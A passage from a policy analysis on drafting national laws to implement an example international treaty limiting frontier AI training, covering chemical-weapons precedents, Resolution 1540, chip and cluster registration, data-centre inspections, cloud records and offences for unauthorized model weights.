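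Chemicals leave better evidence than AI training does. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a sample and may find traces of it in soil long after its use. A trained model's weights file shows how many weights the model has, but not how much computation was used to train it. To establish that, an inspector would need software logs, cloud invoices and electricity records, all of which the developer or its supplier controls and could delete. An implementing law for the example treaty should therefore require developers to keep those records for several years and make destroying them an offence.

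Intended purpose decides most questions about chemicals, but it would be of little use in an AI statute. A model trained for medical research may end up with the same abilities as one trained to find weaknesses in computer networks. The numerical limit in Article 1 of the example treaty avoids arguments about intention, but it is easier to evade because a developer can plan to stay just beneath it.

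### American, British and Chinese laws

Britain passed the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 before it ratified the Convention. The Act makes it an offence to use, develop, produce, possess or help to transfer a chemical weapon, punishable by up to life imprisonment. It applies abroad to British companies as well as British nationals, which is more than Article VII requires. The Act also requires a licence for Schedule 1 chemicals, lets ministers demand the information that Britain has to declare, and gives international inspectors a right of entry.

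The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, four days before it entered into force, but Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998. The Act's main offence, in section 229 of title 18 of the US Code, is to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or threaten to use one. Offenders can be imprisoned for any number of years, or sentenced to death or life imprisonment if someone dies. The offence also applies to American nationals abroad. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a woman who had spread chemicals to injure her husband's lover.

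The criminal offence was easier to establish than the duties on industry. The US Commerce Department issued its rules on company declarations only at the end of 1999, and OPCW inspectors first visited American industrial plants in 2000. For about three years, the United States, one of the Convention's most important members, could not do what it had promised. American law also requires a warrant when an owner refuses a routine inspection, and it lets the president refuse inspections on national security grounds.

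In December 1995 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a decree that divides controlled chemicals into four categories and requires official approval to produce the dangerous ones. Only government-designated companies may import or export chemicals in the first three categories. The decree provides for fines and confiscation and leaves serious cases to the criminal code. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, several ministries, which meet in a joint central body, administer the rules along with local authorities.

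The OPCW counts all three countries' laws as complete, although their penalties and methods differ widely. Article VII sets no minimum sentence, and neither does Article 2 of the example treaty. A company considering training a forbidden model could therefore choose the member with the mildest law. A treaty could prevent this by requiring each member to set a maximum sentence of at least, for example, ten years in prison.

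Parts of each law would suit the example treaty. A member that followed the British timetable would have its offence and inspection powers ready on the day the treaty took effect. China's designated trading companies show how an exclusive right can fit into an ordinary set of controls, though China has several such companies and they trade goods that others produce. The American offence exempts government agencies and authorised persons who hold a chemical weapon until its destruction. Congress could exempt the international developer with a similar clause, but this exemption would have to be permanent and cover production.

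### How many members have complied

In October 2003, more than six years after the Convention entered into force, its members adopted an action plan that asked them to improve their legislation by November 2005. The Convention then had a little over 150 members. Only about a third had laws covering every key area, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), a blog article. About 40% had not yet told the OPCW what measures they had taken.

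They missed that date by a wide margin. On 31 July 2025, the latest date in the OPCW's overview, 130 of the 193 members had laws that fully met its minimum standard. Another 36 had partial laws and 27 had reported none. The minimum standard dates from 2013, so these figures are not exactly comparable with those from 2003. The number of members with complete laws has grown by about two a year since 2013, when it was 107. At that pace, the other 63 would need more than thirty years to complete theirs.

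The totals for individual duties vary a good deal.

| What the member must do | Members that have fully done it, July 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Name a National Authority | 192 |
| Prohibit chemical weapons to people and companies | 153 |
| Set criminal penalties for breaking that prohibition | 150 |
| Give ministries power to issue detailed rules | 142 |
| Apply the criminal law to nationals abroad | 132 |
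| Give inspectors access to plants | 118 |
| License the production of Schedule 1 chemicals | 114 |
| Bring the 2020 changes to Schedule 1 into effect | 82 |

Governments complied best with the duties that did not require an act of parliament. They can usually name a national authority by letter, and only Somalia has not named one. The figures for rules on inspectors and licences make compliance look worse than it is, because a country without declarable plants does not need those rules.

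All these numbers come from governments' own reports. In 2025 the OPCW received replies from 136 members and generally carried forward the old entry for those that did not reply. Only nine of the 27 members without a reported law replied. A few governments admitted that they did not fully know their own legislation. According to the OPCW, some countries put other problems ahead of legislating, some lose momentum when elections or staff changes remove the people who understood the subject, and some lack lawyers with the right expertise.

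This record is less alarming for AI than it first looks, because most of the members without any law are small or poor countries with few large data centres, while the United States, China, Britain, Japan, France and South Korea all have complete laws. But chips are easy to ship, so a developer could move to a country with a gap. Iceland, for example, has cheap electricity and a sizeable data-centre industry, but only partial legislation on chemical weapons. A country like this with a similar gap under the example treaty could attract anyone who wanted to train outside the law.

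Members' slowness to adopt the 2020 changes is a more serious warning. In November 2019, after Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, the members agreed to add Novichok agents and some other chemicals to Schedule 1. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW notified governments. Five years later, only 82 members had brought them into national law, while 99 had not or had not reported whether they had. National laws would lag in the same way each time the treaty body used its power under Article 5 of the example treaty to lower the threshold, possibly every year.

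A statute can avoid the delay by referring to the treaty as it changes. Kiribati's implementing act defines "Convention" as the Chemical Weapons Convention together with any later amendments that bind the country. If Kiribati wrote its AI law in the same way, each new threshold would become part of its criminal law without a vote. The British method keeps more domestic control, because a minister has to make an order before an amendment changes the Act. Legislatures that dislike automatic changes could give the minister a short, fixed period in which to make the order.

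Algorithms would also improve during the 180 days of notice. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the same training run would become about 1.7 times as effective in that time, so the treaty body would have to allow for the delay when setting each new limit. Companies still need notice before an act becomes a crime, though 30 days might be enough for the few that work close to the threshold.

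The Convention's minimum standard also omits matters that affect how easily someone could make a weapon. A statement to the members' conference, published by the OPCW (2025), asks members to add trade controls, chemical security rules and oversight of research with both peaceful and military uses. The example treaty would have a similar gap if it limited only large training runs, because better algorithms can make a small run as powerful as a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Legislators would find a ban on research much harder to write than a limit on computation, and much harder to reconcile with freedom of inquiry.

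Complete legislation does not guarantee that the government itself obeys the treaty. The OPCW counts Russia's legislation as complete, but in November 2026 Britain accused Russia of violating Article I by using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

### Resolution 1540

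The Convention binds only states that have joined it. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not, and in 2004 there were many more. That year the Security Council, the UN body of fifteen states responsible for peace and security, adopted Resolution 1540, which ordered every country to legislate.

President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly in 2003 that the United States would seek a resolution making it a crime for private groups to spread weapons of mass destruction. The Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) then discussed an American draft for months before showing it to the ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Each of the five can veto a resolution. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how a broad American initiative against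 proliferation shrank into a narrower code of conduct that all five could accept. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* sets out its main duties in three paragraphs, each beginning with "Decides", which signals a binding order.

1. States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.
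2. States must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, possess, transport or use those weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.
3. States must control the weapons and related materials at home. This means keeping account of them, guarding them physically, policing borders and controlling exports, with penalties for breaches of export law.

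Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540 governs the state's own conduct, and paragraph 2 requires the state to legislate. Unlike Article VII of the Convention, paragraph 2 requires a ban on financing, but it does not mention citizens abroad or a national authority. States decide the wording of their laws and the size of the penalties. The Council also declared that the resolution does not change the rights and duties of members of existing weapons treaties.

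Resolution 1540 is binding because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council determines that a threat to peace exists, it may order measures that UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out. According to Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, the Council could lay down binding rules because it had stated that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to international peace and security.

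A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors how states carry out Resolution 1540. The Council first set it up for two years and has extended its mandate several times, most recently in 2022, until 30 November 2032. The committee's experts keep a matrix for each state, a table of its laws and controls for each type of weapon. More than 180 of the 193 UN members have sent at least one report. A state can report without having passed any law, since the resolution asked for steps that states "have taken or intend to take". The committee does not inspect sites and cannot punish a state whose matrix has gaps.

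### Whether the Council may legislate

When the Security Council discussed the draft of Resolution 1540, several governments objected to the use of a resolution to require national laws. India, which was not on the Council, warned that it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament if they conflicted with its constitution. Pakistan, a Council member that voted for the resolution, also questioned whether the Council could prescribe legislation for the whole world.

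They argue that states normally take on obligations by negotiating treaties, which their parliaments usually approve, and that a state that dislikes the result can stay out. In their view, the Charter lets the Council deal with particular crises, such as an invasion, but not write general rules with no end date. Otherwise, fifteen governments, five of them permanent members, could make law for 193. The permanent members also have nuclear arsenals, which the resolution does not limit.

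Supporters reply that the Charter lets the Council decide what threatens the peace, and doesn't limit it to threats from a named country or emergencies already under way. The Charter's list of non-military measures is open-ended. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the Council had already ordered all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism. Supporters also argued that the matter was urgent. Early in 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology, and a new treaty would have taken years and would not have bound states that stayed out.

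In practice, the supporters have largely won on weapons. India passed its own law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, and the Council has renewed the committee's mandate each time it came up for renewal. They succeeded in large part because no government openly wanted private groups to have nerve gas, so the resolution required little of most states beyond drafting time. A similar order on frontier AI would close down a legal industry in countries that hope to profit from it, giving them much stronger reasons to challenge the Council's authority.

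### A resolution for frontier training

A resolution modelled on 1540 could compel states outside the example treaty to ban private frontier training and to register their chips. The duties in paragraph 3 suit chips quite well, because customs officers can find physical goods, but they are a poor fit for model weights, which a developer can send abroad in minutes without passing a border post.

Resolution 1540's limit to non-state actors would leave a large gap if applied to AI. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A government laboratory that trained a frontier model would fall outside this definition. A private company working under a government contract, as General Electric did at Hanford, probably would too. A state that wanted to keep its best AI company in business could sign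 a contract with it and tell the Security Council that no non-state actor was involved.

If a resolution on AI copied Resolution 1540's definition of a non-State actor word for word, the definition might cover the international developer. Many states would have created the developer, so a court could doubt whether it acted under the authority of any one of them. The host country could solve this by authorising the developer's work, but the developer would then depend on that country's permission. The resolution should instead exempt the developer by name.

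Any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) could veto such a resolution, and the United States rejected international control of AI in September 2026. The Council could therefore act only after Washington and Beijing had agreed on the substance, as a treaty would also require. A resolution could extend an agreed monopoly to countries that refused to join, but it could not impose one on a permanent member that wanted its own frontier models.

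The veto would also make later changes difficult. Once the Council has adopted an order with no end date, any permanent member can block its repeal or amendment. If the resolution set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, one permanent member could prevent the Council from lowering it. The resolution could instead refer to whatever threshold the treaty body had set, but states outside the treaty would then have to enforce, through their own criminal courts, a limit set by an organisation in which they had no vote.

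## Registering and inspecting AI chips, data centres and clouds

Articles 3 and 4 of the example treaty require each member to register large clusters of AI chips and to admit inspectors. National law would have to turn these duties into rules for the firms that make, own, house and rent out the chips. It would also need a rule on reporting what the chips do, which the treaty lacks.

Registration records who holds which chips and where, use reporting records what the chips are doing, and inspectors check both sets of records against the machines. Suppose a company in Leeds correctly registers 2,000 H100s but files no report of their use. The register would not show whether the company is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, and the training would take only about six days. An inspector sent under Article 4 could count the chips but would have no statement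 of their use to check.

Belfield proposes giving auditors of the largest data centres continuous, anonymised usage reports. Inspectors would later check the machines against these reports. He cites a method in which the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to random chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

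### Duties from the chip factory to the cloud customer

Nvidia may design an AI chip, TSMC in Taiwan make it and Dell build it into a server. An investor may then buy the server, keep it in someone else's data centre and let a cloud provider rent it out by the hour. Each knows something the others do not, so a statute could divide the duties among them.

| Who | What the law would require | What officials would learn |
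| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker or seller | Record the serial number and buyer of every AI chip | How many chips exist and who first bought them |
| Chip owner | Register clusters above the line, and report sales, moves and scrapped chips | Where the chips are now |
| Data centre operator | Name the owners who keep machines in the building, report its power use and admit inspectors | Clusters whose owners have not registered |
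| Cloud provider | Check the identity of large customers, log the computing they use and cut off unlawful runs | Who is using rented chips, and how much |
| Cloud customer | Declare the purpose and planned FLOP of each large run, including computing from other providers | Whether separate rentals serve one model |

One company may have several of these duties. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out computing power and trains its own models, so almost every row would apply to it.

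Only a few countries would need detailed rules for chip makers. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is the difficult case because most states do not recognise it, so it probably could not join the treaty. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's position outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons. It still admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

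Article 3 does not define a cluster, so national law would have to. In the MIRI draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same job over a network. The draft also counts the chips' memory, so an owner could not stay under the threshold by using slower chips with a lot of memory. Its only rule for a company that owns many small, unconnected clusters is that the company may not combine them or move them around to avoid monitoring. A national register could count all the chips under one company's control, wherever they are.

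### The MIRI draft's rules

Scher and colleagues propose that every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents be kept in a facility that the government has declared to the treaty's technical body, where inspectors could monitor it continuously. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a list of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. They would update the list every 90 days.

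Moving a chip, even within one country, would require approval, and the government would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, because its owner might otherwise repair it in secret. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they were, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely.

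The draft requires approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The technical body would see the training code and data in advance, and could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. If a hospital trained a model of this size on patient records, foreign officials would have a right to supervised access to the records, which many countries' privacy laws would not allow without a new exception.

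National police and intelligence agencies would search for clusters that owners had not declared. They could go through several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, interview the technicians who build data centres, and look for buildings that use unusual amounts of electricity. Scher and colleagues also suggest payments for owners who come forward, rewards for whistleblowers and undercover operations against illegal dealers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

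The draft treaty requires governments to register every covered cluster within 120 days, but its search plan allows one day for clusters above 10,000 chips, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100 and two years for the rest. A government could therefore miss the deadline without hiding anything. A national law could require owners to register within 120 days and give the police longer to find those who had not.

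### Where to set the registration line

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run in a lower-precision format, at twice an H100's half-precision speed, and do useful work half the time. Each chip then does about 10^15 useful FLOP a second, and sixteen chips do about 1.6×10^16. At that rate, sixteen chips take a little over a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
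| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

If the law required registration only above 1,000 chips, someone with slightly fewer could finish an illegal training run in under two weeks, and the national authority would have no record of the cluster. A threshold of 100 chips would give the authority four months to discover the run by other means. With a threshold of 16, the run would take two years, and by then the chips would be out of date. A lower threshold brings more owners under the law and makes searching harder. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but those with fewer than 100 are quite difficult to find.

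The 16-chip registration threshold is not enough to enforce the approval rule for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, because an unregistered cluster can exceed that limit in about a week. A member that wanted such a rule would have to apply it to anyone who trained a model, whether or not their cluster was registered.

The registration line will also need to fall. If the computation needed for a given ability continues to fall threefold each year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need about 3.7×10^22 in three years, and sixteen H100s could train it in 27 days. Article 5 of the example treaty lets the treaty body lower the training threshold but not the registration line, which Article 3 fixes at 16. Each cut in the training threshold would therefore leave more unregistered clusters able to exceed it. The MIRI draft avoids this by letting its technical body change both numbers. A member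 of the example treaty could give a minister power to lower the registration line at home, but the line would then differ between members.

### What cloud providers already know

Hausenloy and colleagues claim that members would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of their customers' training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) partly supports this claim, drawing on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them.

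Cloud providers know who pays, which machines each customer rents and for how many hours. Customers can give a false name, but they can hardly falsify the machine hours, because the provider controls the machines. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time gives the most computation the customer could have done. If that is below 10^24 FLOP, the customer cannot have broken the law on that provider's machines.

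A ceiling above the threshold proves little, because the customer may have trained ten small models or run a chatbot. Providers normally do not look at customers' code or data, so they have to infer the kind of work from power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy on more than 3,000 jobs. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Even with a 5% error rate, a provider that checked 1,000 lawful jobs could report about 50 innocent customers to the government.

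The compute threshold affects how many customers cloud providers must check. Heim and colleagues had in mind the American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which they estimate would take a customer about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Very few customers rent that much. The example treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, so providers would have to check many more companies and universities.

The claim fails for firms that train on their own machines, such as Meta, because no outside provider keeps records of their use. They would have to log it themselves, and inspectors would need independent evidence such as electricity bills.

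Customers who rent bare machines, with none of the provider's software running on them, are a less serious problem. The provider still has billing records and can measure power and network traffic from outside, but it may not be able to see how hard each chip is working. A statute could count the most computation the rented chips could have done as training unless the customer showed otherwise. This would be fair only if customers knew in advance which records to keep.

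When a customer spreads a job over several providers, each one sees only part of the computation. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total, since a high rate may show that a customer is doing part of a larger job. They also want all providers to report in the same form, so that an authority can add up the parts. If some providers are in other countries, the authorities there would have to share their records.

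American banks must report large cash transactions, and some criminals split their deposits to stay below the limit. Congress made the splitting itself a crime, so prosecutors do not have to prove where the money came from. An AI statute could likewise punish anyone who divided a training run among cloud providers to avoid a report.

Hausenloy and colleagues' claim is therefore about half right. Providers already make the measurements, but no general duty obliges them to keep the records for a set time, combine them with other providers' records or send them to a government. Such a duty would also stop providers from avoiding liability under Article 2 by not asking questions. The "chip directory" in their longer-term plan would be new monitoring.

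### Laws in force and bills

The United States came closest to a register of large clusters under President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 told companies to report the existence and location of any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The department had also proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but that rule was not final when Biden left office.

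Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country, exempted 18 allies and capped total sales to most other countries. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Even in force, the rule would have left gaps in enforcing a treaty like the example. Many foreign buyers could each have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a week.

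Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. As introduced, it would require makers to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location before exporting them, and exporters to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. The Commerce Department could keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them. This record would serve as a chip register, but it would omit chips that stay in the United States.

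Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the Senate on 25 March as S. 4214, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. The Energy Secretary would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, covering its finances, energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and refuse future permits to operators that did not comply.

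The Senate bill would create much of the system needed to carry out Articles 3 and 4, but the reports would not have to include how many chips a site has or what they are used for. It covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define, and sites above 20 megawatts with certain power or cooling equipment. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, far below that threshold. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Both it and the Chip Security Act will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first.

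European Union law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and data traffic every year, but not their AI chips. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts, so a site with several hundred of them could stay below the threshold and still perform 10^24 FLOP within a month. The EU could add chip numbers to the existing form and lower the threshold for sites that hold AI chips, which would be quicker than creating a new register.

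### Inspections and the right to refuse them

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes between locating chips and verifying how they are used. To check a register of chip locations, inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could start this at once. Chips that report their own location would need fewer visits, but only if owners could not extract the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself.

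Verifying use is much harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres log all their chips' work and show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could check the log by rerunning some of the jobs, but the owner would have to trust the place where they did so. Another idea is to limit the data that groups of chips can exchange. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could have fast links to each other but slow links to other groups, so that the group could answer users' questions but not join others in a training run. By the arithmetic above, however, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about three months, so inspectors would need to visit more often than every three months or insist on smaller groups.

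In the United States, an owner can often refuse entry to an inspector without a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to enter an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho after its owner had turned him away. But the standard for such a warrant is lower than in criminal cases. A judge can issue it without evidence of a violation if officials chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria.

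The Court has made an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also tell owners that inspections will take place and limit their time, place and scope.

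AI data centres might not count as a "closely regulated" industry, which US officials can sometimes inspect without a warrant. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running junkyards. It refused to add hotels. A Los Angeles ordinance had made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show the police their guest registers. The Court struck it down because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. A cloud provider's customer records resemble a guest register, so the same problem would arise if officials could demand them on the spot.

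A statute could meet these rulings with four provisions:

1. The national authority publishes a neutral plan, for example two visits a year to every registered cluster and further visits to sites chosen at random.
2. If an owner refuses entry, a judge can issue a warrant on proof that the site falls under the plan.
3. Companies that receive a demand for records can challenge it before any penalty applies.
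4. Until the judge decides, the owner must not move chips or delete logs, and officers may guard the site.

The last provision matters because ten thousand H100s can pass the threshold in just over a day. In *Patel* the Court accepted that officers who reasonably suspected that someone would alter a register could guard it while they waited for a hearing. Judges would have to be available at night and weekends. The plan in the first provision would not justify a search for an undeclared cluster, for which the police would usually need evidence of a crime and an ordinary warrant.

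Congress could also require licences and regular inspections for every large cluster, and then argue that the industry had become closely regulated. Relying on this argument would be unwise because an adverse ruling could halt inspections nationwide. A statute requiring reports from cloud companies would also have to expressly override the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process.

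### Whether governments are losing the ability to enforce

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may soon be unable to restrain AI. He works at MIRI and starts from its draft agreement. A ban on large training runs works only if governments can find the chips, which smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading to more places. New methods may let small clusters far apart train a model together, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation required.

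Some of these changes would be almost impossible to reverse. A dangerous model might take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody could prove that its owner had deleted every copy. Because there would be no clear warning before it was too late, Barnett wants governments to track chips now, even if they have not decided to restrict training.

How much the spread of chips matters depends on the compute limit for training runs. Barnett concedes that most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but argues that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. He is right at a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 hidden H100s in one place could exceed in 12 days. At a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they would need more than three years, so a government that wanted to control only the very largest runs would have much longer to act.

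The spread of chips may also be easier to reverse than Barnett suggests. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually last only a few years, and Barnett accepts that tracking new production is much easier than finding chips already sold. If governments tracked every new chip, the stock of hidden chips would gradually lose its value. This would not help against a developer that used the hidden chips straight away.

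His strongest argument is that algorithms are improving. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. At the higher rate, sixteen H100s could do in 12 days next year what takes them two years now, and a register that started at 16 chips would be out of date almost immediately. At the lower rate, it would be useful for several years. No register can slow this progress, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research.

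Barnett would have governments require new AI chips to report their location securely at all times, and support research into equipment that can distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model. He acknowledges that this equipment has not moved beyond prototypes. If both measures worked, finding chips and checking their use would become easier, even as better algorithms made the limits harder to maintain. His classification of the changes as reversible or irreversible is his own judgement.

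Barnett describes the cost of his measures as relatively small, but some would burden particular groups. He suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they would rent computing power from large providers instead. Universities and start-ups would then depend on a few cloud companies, some of which compete with them.

A country could require chip makers and dealers to keep sales records and hand them over on request. This would cost far less and would not need a treaty. Chips become harder to trace as owners resell them and dealers go out of business.

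## Crimes of possessing, hosting or distributing unauthorized model weights

A ban on training does not cover copies of a model that already exists. Suppose a company in a country outside the example treaty trains a model with 3×10^24 FLOP and puts the weights online. Article 2 covers only training and the supply of computing for it, so Britain would have no duty to punish a man in Leeds who downloaded the weights, the website that hosted them or a firm that sold a product built on them.

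A legislature could make any of five acts an offence:

- Possessing weights means having a copy under one's control, whether on a laptop or in a rented storage account.
- Hosting means storing copies that other people upload, as Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, does.
- Distributing means giving someone else a copy, for money or free.
- Importing means bringing a copy into the country. For a file, this adds little to the offences of possessing and distributing, except when someone carries a disk across the border.
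- Running means using the weights to produce answers. A customer can do this without having a copy, by paying for access to a server abroad.

An offence limited to unauthorized models would not cover weights stolen from the international developer, because the developer trained those models lawfully. The stolen weights would probably be the most dangerous in circulation, so the statute should also cover any copy held without the developer's permission.

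### Precedents in Britain and the United States

Britain has gone furthest towards making possession of an AI model a crime. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so the offence covers both weights and a website that runs them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. British companies can commit the offence abroad, and directors who consent to it are also guilty.

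The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gave the Act's effective date as 29 June, but in late July the official text still showed section 72 as not in force. A neighbouring section, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers people who make, adapt or supply tools for faking intimate images, but not those who only possess them.

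The British test would not work for the example treaty because it depends on a model's purpose. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets people who optimise ordinary models for abuse, for example by training them on abuse images, and not AI developers. A court can judge that purpose from the training images or the seller's advertising. An unauthorized model may have the same purpose as a lawful chatbot and behave the same way, because only the computation that went into it makes it illegal.

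Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* in January 2025. His office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose low-cost model had just caused a sharp fall in American technology shares. The bill would ban imports of AI technology developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It defines "technology" to include software and anything else that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Wilful violations would carry the penalties of export-control law, including up to 20 years in prison.

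Hawley's bill does not define importation, so a court would have to decide whether an American who downloads DeepSeek's weights from a server in Virginia has imported them. The import ban would not cover someone who downloaded the weights before it took effect. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill could stifle American innovation. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes.

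The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department abandoned before companies had to comply, would have required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models with published weights, and secret models less powerful than the best published one. The rule could have stopped a company from selling secret weights to a foreign buyer, but it would no longer have applied once the weights were public, when most copying happens.

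The Sanders-Casar bill would ban acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it, according to Tom's Guide. The sponsors' one-page summary lists only development and deployment as banned, but adds that the new AI department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Under a ban on acquiring but not possessing, a person who obtained a copy before the law took effect could keep it. The bill defines the banned systems by their abilities, so it would not cover an ordinary model trained above 10^24 FLOP.

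### How a court would identify an unauthorized model

The simplest way to identify a file is by its fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes it. People routinely round weights to fewer digits so that a model fits on a smaller machine, which changes the fingerprint but barely affects the model's answers. British border officers have a similar problem with abuse images. They can scan a phone in about 15 seconds, according to a government factsheet, but the scan finds only files already in a police database.

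An expert can usually recognise an edited copy of a model by comparing its weights with the original's, because further training tends to change each weight only slightly. Someone could disguise a copy by shuffling the order of the units in the network, which does not affect its answers, but an expert who suspected this could often undo it.

These comparisons work only if investigators have the original weights. They cannot tell from an unfamiliar file how much computation went into it, so prosecutors would need the developer's records or testimony from former employees. A company outside the treaty would be unlikely to hand over its records.

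The treaty body could publish a list of models that it had found to be unauthorized, with its evidence and a reference copy for the authorities. National courts could then convict people who knowingly dealt in a listed model. Defendants would have to be able to challenge the listing, because otherwise a foreign organization would have decided part of the criminal case against them.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, would still be a problem. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 along with six such models, which were based on other companies' weights and contained none of R1's. A small model distilled from an illegal one would have much of its ability but none of its weights, and training it might take far less computation than the limit allows. A statute could ban deliberate distillation from a listed model, but it could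 not sensibly ban every model whose training data happened to include some of that model's answers, because those answers would soon be all over the internet.

### Drafting the offences

A member could write the weights offences as follows.

1. It is an offence to distribute an unauthorized model, or to run one in the course of business, while knowing what it is or consciously ignoring a serious risk that it is unauthorized.
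2. It is an offence to keep a copy knowingly for more than 30 days after learning that the model is on the treaty body's list.
3. A hosting site commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out.
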